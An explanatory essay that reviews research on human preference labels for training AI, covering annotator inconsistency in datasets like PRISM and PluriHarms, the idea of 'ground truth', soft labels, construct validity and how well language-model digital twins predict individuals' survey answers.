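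The people who narrowed their criteria may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. A system should trust their later choices in the first case and their earlier ones in the second, but the choices are the same in both. The last group is just as hard to interpret. Its members answered faster than the group with unstable answers and stable models, which could indicate carelessness. The researchers report that changes in feature importance rose strongly over the sessions in this group, but their measure is a running total, so it could not have fallen.

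People whose choices were less stable were harder to predict. Neural networks trained separately on each person's choices, using the Bradley-Terry approach, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable. For a single language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was only 5 points, but it did worse than the personal models in every group. Some of the difference between groups is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict inconsistent answers.

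Models trained on one session made more errors the longer people in the least stable group went on answering questions. The rise was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and just short of significant for the second. Constant carelessness would produce a high error rate but not a rising one, so something behind these people's choices probably changed, perhaps their moral views, their strategy for getting through the questions, or their attention. Keswani and colleagues think choices alone cannot show which of these changed, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

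### Inconsistent ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful requests to a chatbot are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 19.9% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

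Neither percentage cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved replies that were not identical, and an annotator may reasonably score the better reply higher. PRISM's 19.9% rate is also uncertain. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold found 54.9% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent, and the researchers don't reconcile the two results. The higher rate fits better with the reported average difference of 23.7 points across all pairs. If only 19.9% of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average.

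The PluriHarms figure counts some reasonable differences in ratings as inconsistencies. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, asking what personal details a school records about its pupils is more intrusive than asking how it records grades. In 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, annotators had rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

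The other three pairs are a better test because the two prompts in each pair made essentially the same request in different words. In these pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

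Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences to the wording. They are probably right about the reactor prompts, since the average rating was 15 points lower for the second version. The evidence is weaker for a pair of questions about finding security flaws in an app. Individual ratings often moved by more than 30 points, but the two averages were only one point apart. Random error would produce the same pattern, and PluriHarms contains no identical prompts that could be used to measure that error.

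#### Forty-four exact repeats

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person's scores for the same reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored a chatbot's greeting in response to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about such content. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader might find that reply balanced on one day and evasive on another. Four cases looked like rating mistakes, such as scores of 47 and then 1 for a reply that only repeated the question. They classified the remaining case as a real but unsettled opinion.

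The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so, as they acknowledge, the cases show that extreme inconsistency occurs but not how common it is. To work out a rate, they would also need the exact repeats on which people gave similar scores. They do not give the time between ratings, so a case could reflect a slip within minutes or a change of mind over weeks.

The classification depends on the researchers' judgment too. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic content as non-attitudes, which they take as a sign that their categories are meaningful. But they had used the type of content to decide whether a preference was plausible, so this result partly follows from their method. An annotator with a stable view of greetings might still give them different scores if she judged each one against whatever she had just read.

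### Do consistent annotators see more harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistencies in ratings do not cancel out in a large sample, as random ones largely would. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from all those the annotator rated. They interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65.

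They also simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and labelling the prompt harmful if most rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators reversed the majority label for 17 prompts, which the paper gives as 18.6% without stating the total. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it for 11, so some of the reversals may come from using a smaller pool.

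The link between consistency and harsh ratings could also arise because the scale stops at 100, a possibility the researchers do not discuss. Suppose a strict annotator rates four increasingly harmful prompts 90, 95, 100 and 100, while a lenient one rates them 40, 60, 80 and 100. Both would give the same scores if asked again. But the variance of the strict annotator's ratings is about 17 and that of the lenient one's is 500. Unless their ratings elsewhere differ just as much, the lenient annotator will get a far higher ratio and look less consistent because she used more of the scale to distinguish between the prompts.

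This ceiling effect may not explain the whole correlation, but it makes the ratio a poor basis for discarding people's ratings. A developer who filtered by the ratio could remove the annotators who draw the finest distinctions and end up with a stricter model, without removing any guesses. Asking the same people to rate the same prompts again would show whether the lenient annotators are less reliable.

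### Objections to repeating questions

Some engineers would answer that they already have statistical models for noisy data, with separate error rates for each annotator and each question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the patterns, but think they would not clearly distinguish non-attitudes, which developers should leave out, from constructed preferences, which still carry some information. They add that standard noise models work poorly when errors lean in one direction. This second point depends on their evidence that inconsistent people are more lenient, and the ceiling effect weakens that evidence.

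Annotators who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and their inconsistency varies with the content and wording of the question. The researchers cite this as evidence against the simpler explanation of inattention, which clearer instructions and stricter screening could fix. Screening by type of person would not help much either, because age, education, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences between annotators.

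Their answer on cost is convincing, because repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 labelling project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with 20 or more other items between the original and the repeat so that people do not just remember their first answer. The repeats would identify people who answer at random, but would not separate those with no preference from those who construct one on the spot.

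They concede that they have not tested whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent answers produces a better reward model. They also accept that many judgments, especially between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, probably reflect stable preferences.

### How the question changes the answer

Developers can also make answers more consistent by changing how they ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this to get people to answer in the way a learning algorithm assumes they do.

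Participants in the study compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Some algorithms assume that people prefer the route with the higher total so far. Others assume that people prefer the route with less regret, meaning that it falls less short of the best possible play. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination can have both a higher total and more regret than the alternative. The researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules, then tried several ways of steering them towards one standard or the other.

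| Method | People in each group | Shift towards higher totals | Shift towards lower regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the total or the regret for each route | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach it in one game, then ask about another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small | Too small to rule out chance |

The question "Which path do you prefer?" was reworded as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A third wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was used in a version of the game with an element of chance. It was meant to focus people on the rewards they could expect overall, but the only statistically significant shift was towards lower regret.

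The groups were small, and the significance tests compared individual answers, although answers from the same person are not independent. The clear shifts are still hard to dismiss, particularly in the larger groups. Because the scoring rules gave everyone the same aim, these shifts show that people's answers can change systematically while their aim stays the same. If a company revised its instructions halfway through a labelling project, the data could show a similar shift, and a model that allowed for changing preferences might record it as a change in what people want.

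In most of the experiments, reward functions learned from the steered answers led to good play more often. The exception involved people who had learned to calculate totals. Their answers matched the assumed standard more closely, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed worse. Closer agreement with a model's assumptions does not guarantee that the data contain what the model needs. It also does not show that people would have chosen the assumed standard themselves. In this game, participants who received no steering already leaned towards regret.

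People may also change their answers without any steering, because they know that a machine will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, using five experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who rejects an unfair split gives up the money they were offered.

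According to WashU, the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the sums ranged from $1 to $6. Participants who believed their decisions would teach an AI to play were consistently more likely to reject unfair offers, even when it cost them money. An AI trained on their decisions would overestimate how often people reject such offers in ordinary play. That would be a flaw in a system meant to predict what people do, but perhaps not in one meant to follow the standards people want an AI to have.

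It is unclear whether the participants were trying to set such standards, because the researchers did not ask about their motives. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The participants kept insisting on fairness after they learned that their decisions would no longer train the AI. Training the AI had changed how they played, so even a careful retest would have measured people already changed by the first test.

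## In what sense are human labels "ground truth"?

Ground truth means the reference values that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. A reward model passes its test if it picks the same answers as the people who labelled the test data. If some of those people would pick differently a second time, it seems odd to call their labels the truth. Critics of the term also object that people have to make many choices before anyone can label anything, and that a single correct label hides disagreement between annotators. These objections would apply even if each annotator were perfectly consistent.

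### From aerial reconnaissance to machine learning

The term "ground truth" probably comes from military reconnaissance. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, found it in CIA documents from early 1964 about interpreting data collected from aircraft. There it meant finding out what was really on the ground, including the weather and the materials in the target area. Scientists who study the Earth from aircraft and satellites were using it by 1965. It then spread to other fields, and by 2021 it had appeared in the titles, abstracts or keywords of about 6,000 papers on remote sensing and 22,000 in computer science and engineering.

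Woodhouse, who works in remote sensing, thinks the term "ground truth" suits clear-cut categories, such as whether a field contains wheat, which someone standing in the field can check. He thinks it misleads people about most other measurements. For example, weather stations in Greenland measure how much sunlight the surface reflects over an area of at most 346 square metres, while one satellite pixel covers about 214,000. When the two disagreed, scientists often blamed the satellite. A drone survey found that the stations could overestimate the reflectivity of the whole pixel by up to 10%, because the surrounding surface was uneven. The stations' instruments were accurate, but they measured too small an area to represent the pixel. Woodhouse suggests "best available measurement" as a more modest name.

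Machine learning researchers kept the term, but they often have no physical place to check whether a label is right. Kang (2023), in *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)*, describes ground truth as whatever a system assumes to be true. One of his examples is software that analyses a job applicant's voice to predict "employee fit". Before the software can be trained, someone has to define employee fit and express it in numbers, and Kang argues that the system is not feasible. Santini (2006) had already objected to tests of image search that assumed a single set of categories was correct, regardless of who was searching or categorising.

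### The choices behind a label

In *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that a ground truth results from human decisions about which categories to use, which sources and instruments to trust, what to record, and who assigns and checks the labels. Different decisions would produce a different ground truth for the same task.

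In their clearest example, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. They then grouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained a new model, which scored 92%. The second model may have been no better at recognising terrain, because confusing two of the original types no longer counts as a mistake if both belong to the same broader type. Nobody can say which set of labels is right without knowing what the model is for. A team choosing a landing site for a rover, for example, would have to decide which distinctions matter. Similarly, a form that asks people to choose between answers A and B will produce different labels from one that also offers "about the same".

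Labels also depend on the sources and instruments used to make them. One catalogue of Martian craters counted a crater as fresh only if there were images of the spot from before and after the impact, so it probably omits some recent craters. A popular mushroom dataset, following a field guide, puts species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and no longer shows which species those were. That caution is sensible for foragers, but a model that correctly recognised one of those species as harmless would be marked wrong.

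In RLHF, one of these choices is who supplies the labels. Högberg and colleagues note that OpenAI used 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers warned that these contractors were "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use or be affected by the models.

#### Removing the pictures that caused disagreement

*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) describes how computer scientists make these choices. Jaton spent two years in a laboratory where some researchers worked on saliency detection, finding the part of a picture that first attracts attention. People notice different things, so for years nobody could agree on how to score an algorithm.

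In 2007, another team found a way round this. They collected about 130,000 images and selected 20,840 that they thought contained one salient object. Three people drew a box around the object in each image, and the team kept the roughly 13,000 images on which the boxes largely coincided. They made the problem measurable partly by discarding the images people disagreed about, which were more than a third of those selected.

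The researchers Jaton followed wanted an algorithm that could handle faces and cluttered scenes, so they built their own ground truth from 800 images labelled by 30 paid workers. Their algorithm beat its rivals on these images. A conference rejected their paper, partly because they had not tested the algorithm on the older datasets. One of the researchers explained that those datasets contained hardly any faces, and Jaton thinks that algorithms designed for the older datasets would have beaten theirs on them. If so, each algorithm was best at the problem its own ground truth defined. A reward model may likewise look best when its developers test it on judgments from the same labelling project that supplied its training data.

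#### What expert labels leave out

Expert labels have similar limits. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports on 11 months spent observing how managers at a US hospital evaluated five AI tools for radiology. All five had high published accuracy but disappointed in the hospital's own trials. The managers concluded that the labels recorded what experts had decided ("know-what") but not the practices they used to decide it ("know-how"). In one study of mammograms, the doctors who supplied the labels had not looked at patients' earlier scans, because the researchers wanted a fair comparison with the software. Radiologists consider it malpractice to skip that step with a real patient.

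The hospital's trials also had weaknesses. The mammogram tool's developers had used biopsy results as their ground truth, but the hospital compared the tool mostly with one radiologist's opinion, so when the two disagreed, either could have been wrong.

### When annotators disagree

In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty proposed treating disagreement between annotators as a signal. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes their CrowdTruth framework, which combines annotators' answers into a distribution and allows for differences in expertise and guideline design.

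In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates plausible differences between labels, which she calls human label variation, from errors such as slips of attention. She thinks a single ground truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but often not for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She also points out that most researchers who develop methods for learning from disagreement still test them against a single correct label.

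#### Five annotators, split three to two

Suppose five annotators compare two answers from a chatbot. Three prefer A and two prefer B, so the dataset records A as correct. On 100 questions with the same split, a model that always picks the majority's answer would score 100% while contradicting 200 of the 500 judgments. If the same two people were outvoted every time, the model would get their preference wrong on every question, and the score would not show this.

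The majority label also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of all potential annotators prefer A, a random panel of five will have a majority for A only 68% of the time. The other 32% of the time, the ground truth would be B, and a model that answers A would score zero on that question.

A soft label keeps the split, recording 60% for A and 40% for B. If q is the probability that the model gives to A, its loss is

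−[0.6 · log(q) + 0.4 · log(1 − q)]

With a majority label, the loss is just −log(q). Lower numbers are better, and the two kinds of label favour different models:

| Model's probability for A | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The model that is nearly certain of A scores better against the majority label, while the one that predicts the split scores better against the soft label. A reward model can also learn the split if developers train it on all five judgments instead of the majority vote. The Bradley-Terry model would then put A ahead by log(3/2), or about 0.4 points. But it would give A the same lead if everyone mildly preferred A and often made mistakes. In both cases, the final stage of RLHF would push the chatbot towards A.

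A single 3–2 split is weak evidence that annotators' preferences differ. If all five preferred A and each reported it correctly 80% of the time, they would still split 3–2 in favour of A on 20% of questions. If none of them had a preference and they all guessed, they would split that way on 31% of questions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a model that gives each annotator their own true label for each item and separately estimates how reliably they express it. Researchers would need the same people to judge some items more than once to separate differences in preference from reporting errors without strong assumptions.

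#### Training on the whole distribution

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training on majority votes forces models to be falsely confident about ambiguous cases. There is some evidence that soft labels help. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared them with label smoothing, a standard technique that adds a little uncertainty to every label. The model's predictions diverged from the spread of annotators' answers by an average of 0.36 with soft labels and 0.47 with smoothing.

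How much this matters depends on the data. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), new annotators relabelled two image datasets. Their majority label differed from the original for about 33% of images in Mukhoti, an ambiguous dataset, but for only about 3% in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This was true even though the annotators were unanimous on just 60% of the MNIST images. An occasional dissenting annotator is therefore no reason to doubt the majority label for a digit.

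Collecting several human labels for every item is expensive, so some researchers have asked whether a language model could supply the distribution of labels instead. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), model-generated distributions only partially match human disagreement.

Soft labels don't solve the problem of changing preferences, since pooling judgments from different periods can still hide a change.

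### Does a rating of "helpful" measure helpfulness?

Even unanimous annotators may be measuring the wrong thing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish, as social scientists do, between a construct, such as socioeconomic status, and a measurement of it, such as income. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so measuring it always depends on assumptions. Construct validity is how well the measurement captures the construct.

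They begin with a simpler case, a person's height:

measured height = true height + error

If errors in measuring a person's height are random, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But on dating websites, both men and women tend to overstate their height, and averaging a thousand profiles would not remove the exaggeration. Similarly, adding annotators would reduce the random error in ratings of helpfulness, but if annotators tend to mistake confidence for competence, that bias would remain in the average.

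Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises. For ratings of helpfulness, they raise questions like these:

| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do obviously useful answers get higher ratings than useless ones? |
| Content | Do the ratings cover everything that makes an answer helpful, including accuracy that annotators may be unable to check? |
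| Convergent | Do they agree with other measures, such as whether people complete their tasks? |
| Discriminant | Do they also reflect something else, such as length or flattery? |
| Predictive | Do they predict how well people do after acting on the answers? |
| Hypothesis | Do they fit what researchers already expect, for example that beginners need more explanation than experts? |
| Consequential | What happens when developers train a model on them? |

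Consistency, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes as test-retest reliability, is a separate matter. Someone who always chooses the longer answer would pass a retest, but a developer would learn little about helpfulness from their choices.

People may also disagree about what a label should measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many debates about how to measure fairness are really debates about what fairness is. The word "helpful" raises the same problem. One developer may call an answer helpful if people like it when they read it, and another if it leaves them better off a month later. Those developers disagree about values, and a better rating form would not resolve that disagreement.

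### People who respond to their labels

A crater stays the same whatever a catalogue calls it, but people can find out how others classify them and change as a result. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect, because the changes in people can alter what the classification describes. One of his main examples was multiple personality disorder. As the diagnosis became better known, more patients showed the symptoms that doctors expected, and the accepted description of the disorder changed too.

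*The epistemic and performative dynamics of machine learning praxis* describes a similar circle in machine learning, in which people act on a model and their actions often change the thing it represents. Suppose a music service tells a listener that she is a jazz fan, and she starts to think of herself as one and plays more jazz. The label is now more accurate, but that doesn't show it was right in the first place, because it may have given her a new taste rather than helped her notice one she already had.

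In Hacking's account, looping happens when a classification affects someone because she or the people around her know about it. Other kinds of influence don't require this knowledge. A service could change what a user listens to just by recommending jazz, without her ever knowing how it had classified her.

### Constructed labels need not be arbitrary

In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, Jaton argues that ground-truth datasets are deliberately constructed and therefore "limited and arbitrary". The word "arbitrary" goes too far. Somebody decided how to classify the mushrooms of unknown edibility, but a poisonous mushroom will make people ill however it is labelled. Researchers can have good reasons for a choice even when they could have chosen differently. Högberg and colleagues themselves advise matching a ground truth to its intended use, which assumes that some choices are better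 than others.

It matters more whether anything outside the labelling process can show that a label is wrong. If a radiologist labels a growth as benign, a biopsy or later scans may reveal cancer. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research suggesting that up to 12% of breast cancers in the US go undetected at the first mammogram. Researchers could calculate that figure only because they had evidence other than the radiologists' labels. Such checks are slow and expensive, so developers often settle for expert opinion. Some medical labels have no such check. For example, radiologists have several accepted ways of drawing the edge of a brain tumour on a scan, and the results differ.

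Without an outside check, errors in the labels can be mistaken for errors in the model. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (Foody, 2024) used simulations to show that mistakes in reference data can substantially bias estimates of accuracy. If 12% of the labels in a test were wrong, a perfect model would score 88%, while a model that matched every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

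No test can check a person's stated preference the way a biopsy can check a diagnosis. Researchers can ask the same question again, but this tests only consistency, and people in Ariely and colleagues' experiments were consistent about prices that had started from an arbitrary number. Researchers can also observe whether someone sticks with a choice or regrets it, but people may stick with a choice out of habit, and regret may reflect a new preference rather than a mistake about the old one.

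Some of the judgments that developers collect as preferences can be checked against outside evidence. If an annotator prefers one piece of code because she thinks it works, someone can run it. If she prefers one explanation because she thinks it is accurate, someone can look up the facts. Developers could check these beliefs separately and treat only the rest as a matter of taste.

### The case for a fixed reference

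Högberg and colleagues answer the objection that datasets are simply the best available representations of natural facts by pointing out that different choices would have produced different datasets. That is true, though one of those datasets might still be the best for a particular purpose. They also dispute the view that experts or crowds are neutral instruments, since medical experts disagree with each other and with their own earlier assessments, and crowds vary as well. More data may help a model perform well in more settings, but somebody still has to decide what to collect and how to label it. Högberg and colleagues accept that documenting all these decisions takes work, but think it is necessary if people are to use ground truths appropriately.

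A better reason to keep ground truths is that comparing models requires a fixed standard. *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (Jaton, 2021) points out that these datasets define what a model has to learn and make it possible to measure performance. Saliency detection became an active field only after the 2007 dataset gave researchers a way to compare their algorithms. If a company collected new test labels for every reward model, it could not tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from easier questions.

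Högberg and colleagues agree that developers need ground truths, and recommend building more than one for the same problem and comparing the results. Researchers who did something similar with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, found that changing how they sampled the images could greatly alter a model's accuracy.

Högberg and colleagues also recommend considering how often a ground truth needs updating. By Woodhouse's test for remote sensing, a ground measurement stops being a valid reference if the time between it and the satellite's measurement is much longer than the target takes to change. By that standard, labels showing that people want correct arithmetic could stay valid for decades, while labels recording which news stories interest them might be out of date within weeks. A developer could keep one dated set of labels for comparing models and regularly collect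 new ones to check whether the old set still describes what people want.

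## How well do models predict individual people, and what does that show?

Researchers can test a model of a person by having it predict answers it has not seen. A digital twin is a language model that receives one person's past answers and has to answer new questions as that person would. Companies already sell panels of these twins as a substitute for surveys. Whether accurate predictions show that people have stable preferences, and that the model has found them, depends on how researchers calculate the score, what they compare it with, and what they ask the twins to predict.

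### How researchers build and score a twin

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and views on society. To get an answer from a twin, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then answered them again two weeks later. The questions included 177 from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour.

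The twins gave the same GSS answer as the real person 68.85% of the time, and the participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Normalised accuracy, which is a twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, averaged 0.85. The twins therefore matched participants' answers about 85% as often as participants matched their own, but they were wrong on nearly a third of the questions.

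In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. They held back the answers to 88 questions, mostly from experiments on biases in judgment and a study of prices, and used a language model to predict them from the other answers, which it received as text. Participants answered the 88 questions again roughly two to four weeks later. The model's accuracy was 71.7% and the participants' own consistency was 81.7%, a ratio of about 0.88.

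The two studies define accuracy differently. For the GSS, only an exact match counts. Toubia and colleagues give credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%. A twin that answered 4 to every such question would score at least 50%.

### Why 1 is not the highest possible score

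Normalised accuracy can exceed 1 because a model can predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. As in the study of chatbot memories, an error in either answer can make a person's test and retest disagree, while a model has to match only one answer. Someone who reports her fixed answers to yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time will agree with herself on a retest 82% of the time. A model that always gave her fixed answer would match 90% of her reports, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

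| How often she reports her fixed answer | Agreement with herself | Accuracy of a model that always gives her fixed answer | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 1.10 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 1.18 |
| 50% (she is guessing) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The last row describes someone with no preference, who answers at random. Any model will match half her answers, even one that says yes to everything, and will get a normalised score of 1.00. Poor predictions can also get high normalised scores in less extreme cases. If people agree with themselves 60% of the time and a twin is right 57% of the time, its score is 0.95, although it does little better than chance on a question with two possible answers.

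Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* explains that participants repeated the tasks because people's preferences often change. But dividing the twins' accuracy by participants' consistency does not correct for change, because the twins were predicting the first set of answers, which people gave soon after the interview. Suppose people never make mistakes but reverse a tenth of their opinions within two weeks. A twin that matched 72% of their first answers would score 0.80 instead of 0.72, even though its predictions were no better.

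In this case, change probably had little effect. In a November 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues say that few GSS attitudes should change in two weeks. They also compared their retest with the GSS's own panels, which interview the same people every two years, and found that questions with less reliable answers in the panels tended to get less consistent answers over two weeks (correlation 0.68). This suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from the questions, perhaps because some are confusing or ask about things many people have no opinion on.

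### Comparing twins with a guess about the average person

The revised study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and leaves out 27 GSS questions that closely resembled questions in the interview. It also reports the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone.

| Basis of the prediction | GSS accuracy | Accuracy divided by retest | Share of the gap closed between the most common answer and the retest |
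|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Someone who knew nothing about a participant could therefore score 0.75, so most of the interview twins' 0.87 does not depend on knowing the individual. The last column is more informative, though 100% is not a ceiling there either. By this measure, the interviews closed half the gap, while demographic facts closed almost none of it. Part of the gain from interviews comes from the model looking up what people had already said. The interviews contain the answer to about one GSS question in ten, and give the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

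In Twin-2K-500, random guessing was 59.2% accurate, which is a normalised score of 0.72. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, added stronger comparisons. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and preregistered 164 outcomes. They also varied how much information the model was given about each person.

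| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given hundreds of one person's answers, called that person's digital twin, was only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a model with no personal information. Its gain over a model given only demographic facts was too small to rule out chance. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

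Low average error can also hide large errors for unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models complete a personality questionnaire as if they were each person. For openness to experience, GPT-4's predictions were off by an average of 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Drawing scores at random from a large population gave an error of 0.68, but two smaller models had errors of 0.47 without reading any posts.

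GPT-4's error was only 0.2 for the most open quarter of users but about 1.1 for the least open quarter, a difference its average error concealed. Most people in this sample scored high on openness, so a model could achieve a low average error by describing everybody as open. Random draws are also easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, giving everyone the average score produces 29% less error than drawing scores at random. The study tested GPT-4 and three small open models, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so it is weak evidence about what current twins can do. But a low average error can conceal large errors for some people with any model.

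### Telling one person from another

The correlations in the table from Peng and colleagues improved much more than the accuracy did, which the researchers explain with an example. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with full information might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the twins' answers put the two people in the right order. The right order may be enough for a company deciding whom to send a brochure, but it isn't enough for an assistant deciding how much of one person's money to spend.

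Researchers can calculate the correlation between predicted and actual answers in two ways, and the results are not comparable. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared answers across people. In their original paper, Park and colleagues took one person at a time and compared answers across questions, which usually gives a higher number. Suppose people on average rate kindness 9 out of 10, coffee 6 and parking fines 2. If a model predicted these averages for everyone, its predictions would correlate strongly with almost any individual's answers, but they would not distinguish one person from another.

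Zhang and Ma (2026) found this pattern in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, when they tested several newer models on the Twin-2K-500 data. Correlations across each person's answers were medium to large, but those across people on the same question were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

Human inconsistency cannot explain correlations this low. If people's answers vary only through random error, a model that predicted each person's stable answer would correlate with their reported answers at the square root of the retest correlation. A retest correlation of 0.5 would allow a model to reach 0.71. A maximum of 0.2 would require a retest correlation of only 0.04, which would mean that people answered almost at random.

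Twins have done better in other studies. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) tested twins of 500 members of a German household panel on 183 held-out questions. Among 60 combinations of model and method, the highest correlation across people was 0.59 and the highest accuracy was 78.8%. The test questions came from the same survey as the twins' information, so that information may have revealed some of the answers. For example, someone who has no job is unlikely to report a long commute. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects on which the earlier answers probably revealed less. Their best correlation was only 0.23, even though they also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the choice of questions is probably the main reason for the gap between the studies.

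Park and colleagues' revised results support this explanation. Their twins given both interviews and surveys matched the real person on 73% of GSS answers, compared with 64% for a model with no personal information. Peng and colleagues had found the opposite. But in five economic games played for real money, all the twins did about as well as a prediction that everyone would make the average choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, that prediction was off by 0.28 and the twins by 0.27 to 0.29. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games, so more accurate predictions were possible. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after the original data collection and analysis.

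### Can twins replace some of the people in a study?

Suppose a researcher planned to survey 1,000 people but reached only 900, and hopes that twins can make up the difference. She should not simply add 100 twins' answers to her data, because the twins may be biased. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use a safer method that combines twins of extra people with a correction from the people who did answer:

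estimate = λ · (average twin answer for the extra people) + average of (human answer − λ · twin answer) for the people surveyed

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the twins get. If every twin's answer is ten points too high, the error raises the first part of the formula and lowers the second by the same amount, so the bias cancels. But the twins make the estimate more precise only if their answers track which people are above or below average. If the correlation between twins and people is ρ, even unlimited twins can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ². Making up for a missing 10% of participants therefore requires a ρ² of at least 0.10, or a correlation of about 0.32.

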